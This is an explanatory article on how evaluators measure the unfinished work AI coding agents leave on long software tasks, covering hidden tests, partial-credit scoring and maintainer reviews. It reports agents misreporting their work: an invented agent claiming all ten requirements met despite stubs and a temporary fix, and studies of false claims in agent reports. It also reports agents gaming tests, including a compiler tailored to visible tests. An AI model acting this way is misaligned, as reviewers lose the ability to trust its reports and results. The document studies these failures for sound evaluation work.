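# Measuring what AI coding agents leave undone on long software tasks

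## What would a reviewer need to see to judge progress on a long software task?

A coding agent is a language model that works directly on a software project. It reads and edits files, runs commands such as the project's own tests, and uses the results to choose its next step, until it judges the task finished or something stops it. These sessions can be long. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a system that produced complete applications over several hours of autonomous work, with one agent planning, another writing code and a third evaluating it. When a session ends, a reviewer has to decide whether to accept the result, send it back or give the remaining work to another agent. The reviewer may be a person or a second model, and has usually watched little or none of the work.

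### Agents, repositories and tests

The model needs a program around it, called the harness or scaffold. According to *ForgeTrain* (2026), a paper on writing model-training software with agents, the harness provides the loop in which the model acts, gives it tools and instructions, and manages its context, the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. A long task exceeds that limit, and each time the context restarts, the agent must work out again what it has done and what remains.

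*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change how the loop ends without any change to the model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to wrap up tasks early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. Any evaluation of "an agent" therefore measures the model and harness together, as the definitions in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reflect.

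The project is stored in a repository. GitHub, a widely used host for such projects, defines a repository in *About repositories* as a place for code, files and each file's revision history. A commit is one saved change, with a record of who made it and when. A diff is the set of lines that differ between two commits. Programmers usually work on a branch, a parallel version that leaves the main one unchanged, and then open a pull request, which GitHub describes as a proposed change that a collaborator on the project can accept or reject. Coding agents often deliver their work as pull requests too.

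A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run part of the software and compare the result with the expected one. Evaluations of coding agents rely heavily on test suites, and many sort the tests in a way that goes back to Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from twelve Python projects and selected those in which developers had solved a reported problem and also changed the tests. They ran the tests before and after each change and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The agent receives the old code and a description of the problem, and must write its own change.

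A test that fails on the old code and must pass on the new is a fail-to-pass test, and it stands for something the task asks for. A pass-to-pass test already passes on the old code and must go on passing, so it guards what worked before. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, write the conditions out formally. If S is the repository before the change, S′ the repository after the developers' own patch, and T the result of a test, then:

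- fail-to-pass: T(S) = fail and T(S′) = pass
- pass-to-pass: T(S) = pass and T(S′) = pass

Here, the developers' patch shows that the tests work. The evaluator then runs the tests on the agent's version instead of S′. These are usually hidden tests, which the agent cannot see while it works, so it cannot write code merely to fit them.

An agent that changes nothing passes every pass-to-pass test and fails every fail-to-pass test, so a single pass rate over both kinds can be very misleading. *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents) of changes that span several repositories, reports the two rates separately. Its seven combinations of model and harness passed 93% to 99% of the pass-to-pass tests, but 9% to 82% of the fail-to-pass tests. The 89 tasks for which it gives counts have 18,051 pass-to-pass tests and 2,532 fail-to-pass tests, so an agent that changed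 nothing would pass 88% of the total.

This way of scoring works even less well on long tasks. In SWE-bench, the developers' solution edits an average of 33 lines in fewer than two files. *SWE-EVO* (Pham, Le and colleagues, 2026) has 48 tasks built from release notes, each of which requires an agent to make the changes between one version of a project and the next. On average, the solution edits about 610 lines in 21 files, and 874 tests check the result, about 81 of them fail-to-pass. Both benchmarks count a task as resolved only if every one of its tests passes. That rule is clear and mostly adequate for a small repair, but on a task with 81 fail-to-pass tests, an agent that passes 80 of them gets the same zero as one that passes none.

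### Four forms of unfinished work

In an invented example, a company that runs an online invoicing service asks a coding agent to add an export feature with ten written requirements. The agent completes seven of them. For the eighth, export to PDF, it writes a function that only raises the error "not implemented". For the ninth, password protection, it writes a function that accepts a password, ignores it and returns the file unprotected, under a comment that reads TODO. The tenth is that exports from very large accounts must finish, but they fail because the server cuts off any request after thirty seconds. The agent raises this timeout to ten minutes with a command to the running server process, without changing any file. Large exports now finish, but the new timeout exists only in that process's memory, so the next restart will bring back the old one. The agent then reports that it has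 met all ten requirements.

Unfinished work is anything the task required that is missing, broken or only provisionally in place when the agent stops. The simplest form is omission, where the agent wrote no code for a requirement. A fail-to-pass test will catch an omission if someone wrote one for that requirement.

The PDF and password functions are stubs, placeholders with the right name and no working content. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) classes a function as incomplete if it raises an error with a message like "not implemented" or "placeholder", or if it returns a value beside a comment deferring the work. Returning a constant is not enough to make a function incomplete, since the programmer may have intended it. For the same reason, the password function could pass at a glance for finished code if it had no TODO. The raised timeout belongs with the stubs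 because it too only appears to meet a requirement. It is a temporary fix, a change that removes a symptom for now but leaves the cause, or one that is lost on restart.

A reviewer would also need to see whether the agent broke anything that worked before. Programmers call this a regression, and pass-to-pass tests check for it. If the new export code had stopped customers from searching their invoices, the task would be unfinished even with all ten requirements in place.

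Residue is whatever the agent should have cleared away, such as a debugging file, a test account or a record that marks a problem as open. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on deploying and repairing running computer systems, and one of its tasks comes from a real incident at a university computing centre. Strong attempts restored the service and passed 14 of the 15 checks, but left the marker for an open incident in place. Users would not notice this, but the job was unfinished by the operator's standard, so a reviewer must know that standard to recognise residue.

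All four forms differ from technical debt, although they often add to it. The metaphor comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham, quoted in *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (Wiese, 2026), who compared shipping first-time code to borrowing. It speeds development as long as developers repay the loan by promptly rewriting the code. The extra effort that builds up until then is the interest. A later definition by a group of researchers covers design or code that is "expedient in the short term" but "can make future changes more costly or impossible".

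Wiese adds that such debt is harmless in code that nobody will change again. Unfinished work matters even in that code, because a customer who wants a PDF still doesn't have one. Finished code can also carry plenty of debt, for example if the agent built the seven working requirements by pasting the same fifty lines seven times. Pan and colleagues distinguish two problems for whoever works on the code next. The code may be harder to build on, or it may already fail tests of earlier work. The next agent takes over these failures, which they call inherited test failures, without being asked to fix them.

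### The report, the final state and what happens later

The reviewer of the export feature can inspect the agent's report, the software as the agent left it, and what happens to it afterwards.

The report takes the least effort to read, and it often becomes the main account of the work. According to *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), this is because developers rarely follow each action, and an agent that resumes the work in a new session depends on records of the old one. A report can include what no test would reveal, such as a doubt, a deliberate shortcut or a risk that the agent noticed. It can also be accurate even when the work is incomplete. If the agent had written that two functions were placeholders and that the timeout would lapse at the next restart, the reviewer would have known of all three gaps within a minute.

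But a report doesn't prove its own claims, and Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they examined. Omissions are harder to detect than false claims. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a model questions about the state of the work. It scored 52% when it had read only the instructions and the agent's reports, and 93% when it had the full transcript of the session. In the export example, the transcript would include the command that raised the timeout. However, reading all of it uses up much of the time saved by delegating the task.

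Anthropic distinguishes between the transcript and the outcome, using the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For software, a reviewer inspects the outcome by running the tests, reading the diff and trying the program. These checks reveal omissions, regressions and many stubs without relying on the agent to report them honestly.

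How well a reviewer can judge progress depends on the quality of the checks. Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites, where an explicit "flush" command was supposed to send waiting output immediately. One model's patch sent output after every write and left the flush command with no effect. The official test checked only whether a flush had happened at some point, so the patch passed. *Building to the Test* (2026) found a more extreme case, where an agent passed the tests with a throwaway demo while the requested library was dead or absent.

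Even a perfect set of tests captures only one moment, and the reviewer must also choose whether to run them on the repository or the running server, which can differ. The longer timeout exists only on the server, so it won't appear in any diff.

A delayed check is one made after the agent has stopped and something further has happened, such as a restart, a week of ordinary traffic or the next change to the same code. Gao and colleagues use a durability check in some of their tasks, restarting the service to test whether the repair is still there. Checking after later changes shows whether anyone fixes a fault. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through chains of twenty requests, each building on the code left by the one before. Of the 12,401 tests that failed at some request, only 27% passed again at a later one.

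Evidence of this kind usually arrives after the reviewer has had to decide, and it can be hard to interpret. A later task may fail because of the code that the first agent left or because the task itself is hard, and Pan and colleagues point out that a single sequence of changes cannot separate the two. In a real project, other people's edits are another possible cause. Code that nobody changes or runs again produces no delayed evidence.

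### The export feature under each check

Suppose the reviewer has ten hidden tests, one for each requirement, and the test for password protection sends a password but checks only that a file comes back. The results for the three gaps are then as follows.

| Check | PDF export (raises an error) | Password protection (ignores the password) | Large exports (timeout raised in memory) |
|---|---|---|---|
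| Agent's report | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Hidden tests on the running server | Exposed | Missed | Missed |
| Reading the diff | Exposed | Exposed | Missed, unless the reader asks why no file changed |
| Hidden tests after a restart | Exposed | Missed | Exposed |
| A later request to email protected PDFs | Exposed | Exposed if someone reads or tries the function | Exposed only if releasing the change restarts the server and someone runs a large export |

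The agent reports that it met all ten requirements. Nine pass the tests on the running server, eight pass the same tests after a restart, and seven remain once somebody also reads the code. The all-or-nothing rule scores both test results as zero, which hides the difference that the restart revealed. Where the tests run matters as much as when they run. An evaluator who copies the repository to a clean machine and starts the server there gets eight immediately, because the new process reads the old thirty-second timeout from the files.

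## How much of the task had the agent finished when it stopped?

Most evaluations of coding agents score each run as a pass or a fail and report the pass rate, which doesn't show how much of the task the agent finished in the failed runs. This leaves out more information as tasks get longer, because more of the runs fail.

### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates the best-known measure of performance on long tasks, the 50% time horizon, from whether agents pass or fail each task. The horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that an agent completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) bases this measure on the finding that the time a human expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

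METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. For most tasks, METR hires experienced professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. With t for the task's length in human time, the curve is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

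where p(t) is the predicted chance of success, β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half. The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks. It isn't the time for which an agent works, and METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR (2026) estimated that the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. By May 2026 the models had become too capable for the tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's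 GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, enough to turn 40 hours into 17 or 92, if the human completion times were off by as much as people differ from one another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal proportional increases in task length are not equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

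The bigger limitation for a reviewer is that each run counts toward the curve only as a success or a failure. An agent with a horizon of one working week should fail about half of week-long tasks, and the horizon would be the same whether those failed runs left an application missing one feature or an empty directory. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon doesn't show whether it came close on the tasks it always failed.

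### Partial credit

Partial credit replaces the pass or fail with a score between 0 and 1 for the share of the task completed. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, apply it to 46 command-line tasks, from software repair to scientific computing, and split each task into subtasks. When the run ends, a grading program inspects the files, outputs and test results that the agent left behind and gives each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1. Some checks are strict, such as whether a service responds on the expected port. Others are graded, such as the share of test examples that a program gets right. Each subtask also has a weight wₖ, and the score for the task is

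R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ

To calculate R, the grader multiplies each subtask's score by its weight, adds up the results and divides by the total weight. The division keeps R between 0 and 1 whatever scale the weights use. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal gets more weight where a task needs it.

In the invoicing example, the agent met seven of ten requirements and left gaps in PDF export, password protection and large exports. If each of the seven scores 1 and each of the three scores 0 in careful checks after a restart, R = 7/10 = 0.70 with equal weights. But the company may care far more about password protection, since invoices contain customers' details. If that requirement has a weight of 5 and the other nine each have a weight of 1, R falls to 7/14 = 0.50.

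The weights could also be hours of human work, which would bring the score closer to METR's measure of task length. Suppose a programmer would need one hour for each of the seven finished requirements, three for PDF export, two for password protection, and eight for large exports, which need a redesign. The agent would then have completed 7 of the 20 hours of work.

| Weights | Careful checks, after a restart | The ten hidden tests, on the running server |
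|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Password protection 5, others 1 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Hours of human work | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The same software scores from 0.35 to 0.70 in the middle column depending on the weights, so a partial score means little without them. The last column uses the hidden tests from the earlier example, where the password test checks only that a file comes back. Giving password protection more weight now raises the score, because the agent gets credit for a requirement it never met, and no choice of weights can make up for a weak test.

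Li and colleagues ran 17 models on all 46 tasks, for 782 runs. They count a task as solved if R reaches 0.95, which happened in only 50 runs. Another 241 runs scored below 0.05. The remaining 491, or 63% of all runs, made some progress but would have scored zero under pass-or-fail scoring. Ninety runs ended between 0.75 and 0.95, nearly twice as many as succeeded. Two of the models, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, solved nothing, but Kimi averaged 0.25 and reached 0.94 on one task, while Grok averaged 0.10.

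*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that agents got stuck much earlier, with most tasks stalling at less than 30% completion. Its 20 tasks would take an expert an average of more than 1,000 minutes each. The benchmark scores the share of steps completed separately for new requirements and for existing behaviour, and a task passes only if both shares reach 100%. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which has since had several successors, passed 16.7% of the tasks.

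Some LongCLI-Bench tasks are chains in which each step depends on the one before, so a score of 0.3 may come from a single early mistake that made every later step impossible. On a task with ten independent requirements, the same score means seven separate gaps. The formula doesn't account for the order of the subtasks, so a reviewer has to look at the individual scores to distinguish these cases.

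A partial score should also be 0 when the agent has done none of the task. As the WideSWE figures showed, an agent that changes nothing can still pass most of the tests in a large suite. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) checks for this problem before releasing a task by running the grader on the task author's solution, on the untouched repository and on a change that only adds a comment. The solution must score exactly 1 and the other two exactly 0.

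### Blockers and gates

ExpertCrowd-SWE has 100 change requests, which practising engineers wrote for 87 open-source projects. Each has its own list of weighted criteria, typically about ten. Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with an average score of 67.3%. Four of the others, Grok 4.6, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and Gemini 3.8 Flash, earned full credit in only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. With partial credit they scored 32.2% to 40.0%, and Gemini was clearly ahead of the other three. ExpertCrowd-SWE selected tasks that are hard for current models, and LongCLI-Bench also discarded easy ones, so none of these figures measures how often agents finish ordinary work.

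A plain weighted sum of the requirements met can rank worse work above better work. Suppose one version of the export feature meets nine of its ten requirements and lacks only password protection, while another has password protection but lacks two cosmetic options. With equal weights, the first scores 0.9 and the second 0.8, even though the company could release only the second.

ExpertCrowd-SWE handles this with blockers, criteria that the task's author marks as essential. If a blocker fails, the score can't exceed a cap κ, for example 0.60. There are also gates, which are conditions that carry no weight and reduce the whole score to zero if they fail. With weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and criterion scores cᵢ, the score is:

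- 0, if any gate fails
- the smaller of Σ wᵢcᵢ and κ, if every gate passes but a blocker fails
- Σ wᵢcᵢ, otherwise

If password protection is a blocker, so that work without it can score at most 0.60, the version without it drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The other version stays at 0.8 and now correctly ranks higher. The agent's actual work, which met seven requirements, drops from 0.7 to 0.6.

The cap has no effect on scores that are already below it. An agent that met five requirements gets 0.5 whether or not password protection is one of them. A blocker also works only if its check can detect the failure, and the hidden test that accepts any returned file would never trigger the password-protection blocker.

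Gates are useful for detecting damage to existing features, which an average tends to hide. In *LongCLI-Bench*, every model kept more than 98% of the existing behaviour on average, but all of it still worked in only 70.0% to 88.3% of tasks, depending on the model. A gate that requires the repository's own tests to pass would catch the tasks where something broke, but only fourteen of the ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks use any gates. However, failing a gate sets the score to zero regardless of how much work was done, so an evaluator who wants to know both whether the change is acceptable and how much of it was finished has to keep the weighted sum as well.

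### Scoring the work at each commit

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) scores each project repeatedly during the run, rather than only at the end, to show whether the agent progressed steadily, stalled early or lost work it had already done. Each of the 75 tasks begins with a vague request from a simulated user, a model that inspects the agent's work and reveals further requirements one at a time. The agent has to save its plan and commit every revision. GPT 5.5 breaks the full instructions into a checklist of goals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marks the plan and each commit against that checklist.

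Because the checklist stays fixed, the marks can be compared across the run. If three successive commits of the export feature scored 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, a reviewer would know that the last commit failed a requirement the second had met, and would look for the working version in the second. The reviewer could not learn this from the final mark alone.

Some models' plans covered more than 80% of the goals, but almost all models scored lower on their first implementation than on their plan. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the drop partly to real omissions and partly to the marking model, which marked plans more leniently than code. An agent can mention PDF export in a plan without building it, so a plan's score is poor evidence of progress. Early code scores also need careful interpretation, because the user has not yet revealed some of the goals on the list.

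When they stopped, GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had addressed more than 90% of the goals on average, but they had solved 24.7%, 26.7% and 18.8% of the tasks respectively, judged by the original benchmarks' tests and other checks. Almost every correct solution had a checklist score above 90%, but many solutions with such scores were wrong. The marker judges whether the code appears to address a goal, and that code can still contain a bug. When the researchers had a model classify the causes of failure, technical bugs made up about a third of the labels and forgotten requirements another third. Checklist marks are useful for finding requirements the agent dropped, but much less useful for deciding whether the work is correct.

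### When the agent never submits

Kimi K2.6 did badly in *SWE-INTERACT* partly because it usually submitted its work after the user's first correction, before the user had given the remaining requirements. Many other runs end when the agent reaches a limit on steps, money or time while still working. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* has a limit of 90 minutes, and MiniMax M3's runs lasted 90.0 minutes on average. Its scores show how far it had got by the time limit, and a longer limit might have changed them.

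Evaluators disagree about what to do with the work in such cases. Under a strict rule, work counts only if the agent has issued a submit command. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a paper on training small models to advise a coding agent, uses a limit of 150 steps. From step 100, the adviser's instructions include a warning that unsubmitted work will be lost.

The alternative is to grade whatever code is in the repository when the run ends. *Scrouting* (2026), a study of how to choose an agent for each task, describes this approach in the budget-limited version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. The agent gets 50 calls to the model and two dollars. When the budget runs out, the harness automatically submits the current diff.

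The effect of these rules depends on what the agent knows about its limits. SWE-bench Pro's harness does not show the agent its budget. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026), the researchers had to show one agent how many commands it had used, because otherwise it tended to use all its commands exploring and submit nothing. *ProgramBench* (2026), in which agents rebuild programs from scratch, warns them to wrap up when fewer than 20 steps or 10 minutes remain. An agent without such a warning may score lower because it couldn't see the limit and planned its time badly.

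Grading the stopped repository is the better rule for judging how much of the task the agent finished, because a missing submit command doesn't make a working patch less complete. Under the strict rule, an agent that did nothing and an agent that only forgot the last command both score zero. Failing to submit is still a fault, since a user waiting for a pull request gets nothing, but the evaluator can record it separately.

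Grading the stopped repository can also be unfair. Suppose the export agent has nine requirements working and is moving the code into a new file when it reaches the limit. The half-moved code contains a syntax error, so the program won't start and R is 0, though it would have been 0.9 five minutes earlier.

In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed the commands from recorded runs, saved the patch after each command and ran the hidden tests on every distinct version. They covered about 6,000 runs of eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench screened by people for quality. Their main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands on average after its own tests first passed. In one harness, mini-SWE-agent, these extra commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs, and in 80% to 87% of those runs the agent then submitted the patch it already had.

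Would it be safe to stop earlier? One rule ended the run once the agent's tests had passed twice on the same patch. In a replication on new runs this saved 23% of the cost and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point, though the data could not rule out a loss of more than 2 points. Yang, Xue and colleagues break the change in the share of solved tasks, ΔQ, into three factors:

ΔQ = −r · u · δ

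Here, r is the share of runs in which the rule stops the agent, u is the share of those runs in which the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, and δ is the net benefit of those later changes, counting repairs as positive and breakages as negative. Stopping the agent lost 0.3 points in mini-SWE-agent but 2.8 in a second harness, SWE-agent, mainly because u was 10% in mini-SWE-agent and 40% in SWE-agent. For another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, δ was negative because later changes broke more patches than they repaired, which left the final repository on balance worse than an earlier one.

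Giving an agent credit for the best version it ever had would overstate what users can get, because picking that version takes the hidden tests, which no user has. A user could instead rely on the agent's own tests, for example by taking the last patch that passed them. *Done, But Still Working* found that this helped by only 0.3 or 1.3 points, depending on which changes the evaluators counted as part of the patch. Its tasks are small repairs, however, and the rule may help more when an agent works for hours and has many more chances to break something that worked.

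Grading whatever code is there when the agent stops requires defining which changes count. Git, the program that tracks changes in a repository, lets a programmer mark changes as ready to commit, which is called staging them. The researchers at first graded a diff that left out staged changes, and this understated some models' results by up to 7 points.

### Does partial credit flatter work that nobody can use?

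An obvious objection to the weighted formula is that nobody can merge 40% of a change. The formula adds up the requirements as though each had some value alone. This assumption is roughly true for the export feature, because customers can use the seven working requirements while they wait for the others. It is false for a data migration that has moved nine tenths of the records and left the application unable to read either copy.

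Partial credit overstates how ready an agent's work is. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 40.0% in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, but fewer than one run in 25 earned full credit. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, some of which were not software tasks. None of the models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A manager deciding whether to release an agent's work should look at full credit, blockers and gates, and can ignore the average.

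If the reviewer instead has to send the work back or pass it to another agent, they need to know what remains. The individual subtask scores give them a list of what to do next. A bare fail doesn't identify the gaps, and the average helps little because many different sets of gaps could produce an R of 0.7.

The missing share of the score is also a poor estimate of the remaining effort. With equal weights, the export feature is missing 30% of its score, but by the invented hours above, 65% of the work remains. A more direct test would be to give an engineer the unfinished repository, time how long they take to finish the task, and compare that with the time it takes from the original code. If starting from the agent's code, which scored 0.7, is no faster, the partial score has no practical value for that task.

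## What unfinished work do passing tests hide?

The scores in the previous section cover only the work that someone wrote a check for. On many benchmarks, developers wrote the hidden tests to confirm their own solution and had no reason to anticipate every way another solution might fall short.

A better test would expose the export feature's missing password protection, but even ten good tests could miss other gaps. The agent may have written no documentation and no tests of its own to catch later changes that break the feature. It may have built a second file-writing module when the company already had one. PDF export and password protection may each work alone but crash when a customer asks for a protected PDF.

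Whether missing documentation makes a change unfinished depends on the project. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes to merge, may refuse working code that lacks documentation or tests. In such a project, both are part of the task even if they aren't in the request.

### How long would a person need to finish?

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic scoring with human review and estimated how long the remaining work would take. It used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Each issue had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted the issues without seeing the tests. About 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts passed every test from the human developer's pull request.

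The researchers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, one per issue, and asked whether the project could merge them without substantial extra work. None could be merged that way, including the four that had passed all the tests. The shares with each type of defect were as follows.

| Defect | Failed the tests (11) | Passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
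| Major parts of the change lack tests | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

All 15 had at least three of these defects. The two columns are similar except for the core function, so the reviewers could infer almost nothing about the rest of the job from a passing test result. But four pull requests is a very small sample, and the 25% in the first row is one pull request.

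METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to get each of the 15 ready to merge. The average was 26 minutes for the four that passed, so the other eleven would need about 48 minutes each on average.

The average task took 78 minutes from scratch, so about 33% of the work remained in the pull requests that passed and 61% in those that failed. Both shares are approximate because the 78-minute average covers all 18 issues. Pass-or-fail scoring would count the passing pull requests as 100% complete and the failing ones as 0%.

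This measure of unfinished work has advantages over a test score. It puts a missing manual page and a broken function in the same unit, so nobody has to choose weights for them. It can also go above 100%, when an agent's code is so tangled that starting again would be quicker.

The August 2025 numbers are weak evidence for any particular share. The researchers, who were not the original developers, estimated repair times by comparing each pull request with the human version, without making the repairs, and METR calls the results very rough. Because they could see the human version, they may have underestimated the time it takes to discover what is wrong. On the other hand, much of the fixing might not need a person, since a reviewer can tell an agent in one sentence that it forgot the documentation. Both projects also have stricter standards than most software. I wouldn't generalise the 33%,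 but 26 minutes of fixing on a 78-minute task is still a lot of work to remain after the tests pass.

### What maintainers turn down

The reviewers in that study worked for METR, so their standards may have differed from the projects' own. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR instead recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

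The maintainers also reviewed 47 human changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' pull requests that passed the tests.

Maintainers refused some patches over style or the project's conventions. Others had more serious faults that the tests missed, either failing to solve the reported problem or breaking other code. The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable. When METR counted any patch rated above 80% as a success, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so small remaining problems can't explain most of the difference.

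Two choices in the design hid unfinished work from the maintainers. METR deleted stray debugging files before the review, and it asked the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which the 2025 reviewers had found in almost every pull request. The design also put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The human solutions to these tasks changed about 17 lines on average, so the study is poor evidence about work that takes an agent hours.

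### Features that work only one at a time

Larger programs have more parts that must work together, and a test of one part can't show whether they do. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 30 programs that agents had to build almost from scratch. The reference versions range from about 1,500 lines, for a parser for a common data format, to about 110,000, for an operating system kernel.

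The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible validation tests, each of which checks one feature. The evaluators keep back a second set, the held-out tests, which combine those features without adding any requirement that the specification lacks. For a database, one validation test might join two tables and another might group rows. A held-out test would do both in a single query. If s_val and s_test are the shares of validation and held-out tests that a program passes, the gap is

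Δ = s_val − s_test

One agent's database passed 100% of the validation tests but 35% of the held-out ones. The database handled each feature in a separate routine, and the grouping routine couldn't find columns that came from a join.

Zhao and colleagues call Δ the reward hacking gap, where reward hacking means raising a measured score without doing the work it should represent. But when they inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most problems came from features that didn't work together or unhandled edge cases. The gap is therefore better evidence of hidden unfinished work than of an agent's intent. It also has to be read alongside the two scores, because a program that passes only 40% of each test set has a gap of zero.

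The gap was wider on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program (the paper's abstract gives 28), or about 8 points per doubling. Length explains only about a fifth of the variation between runs, since some small programs have parts that are hard to combine and some large ones are easy to split up.

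Part of the trend may come from thinner testing. The shortest tasks average 5,100 lines and 53 validation tests, and the longest average 45,600 lines and 54 tests, so tests per thousand lines fall from about ten to just over one. A team that added tests as its program grew might see a smaller increase.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. Nearly all the models did equally well on the validation tests, and the weaker ones fell behind only on the held-out tests. A manager who switched to a cheaper model and looked only at the validation results would notice no loss. The study used older models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex.

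More working time didn't reliably close the gap either. In one run, the search program around the agent had a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the validation tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It replaced this compiler with a later version, tailored to the visible tests, that passed 97% and 0%. Showing the agent some tests of combined features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

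### Most tests passed, few assignments complete

Each test in those programs came with a written specification, but in a company the requirements are often scattered among colleagues and old documents. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) covers 101 development assignments in a simulated organisation with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to find the other requirements by asking colleagues and reading documents. The two leading models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

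GPT-6 Astra completed eight assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed seven, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026), from the German technology site KIberblick. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass. The reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines of code across 60 files on average.

Xuan gave two models, GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start to test whether agents left work unfinished because they never learned what their colleagues wanted. The models passed about 16 percentage points more of the fail-to-pass tests but completed no more assignments than before.

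If an assignment had n independent requirements and an agent met each with probability p, it would complete the assignment with probability pⁿ. With p at 0.63, a completion rate of 8% implies an n of about 5.5. Raising p to 0.79 should then raise the completion rate to about 27%. The rate didn't change, so the extra passes must have come mostly in assignments where another requirement still failed.

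The detailed analysis of Claude Opus 5.5 suggests that its failures came from both the coding itself and poor tracking of the remaining work. According to KIberblick, in 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could link to a requirement, the agent knew about the requirement but failed to implement it correctly. In 49 runs, it stopped with part of the assignment unfinished. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait for an answer, it never followed up. A language model played the colleagues, and real ones might have reminded the agent.

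*Take It From Here* (2026), which tests agents on taking over existing projects, found a similar limit. Giving agents the correct target requirements raised the average rate of complete delivery from 4.95% to 8.11%. The agents got better at recognising which requirements should stay unchanged and at getting the project to run, but they still failed most tests of the new behaviour.

### Expert checklists

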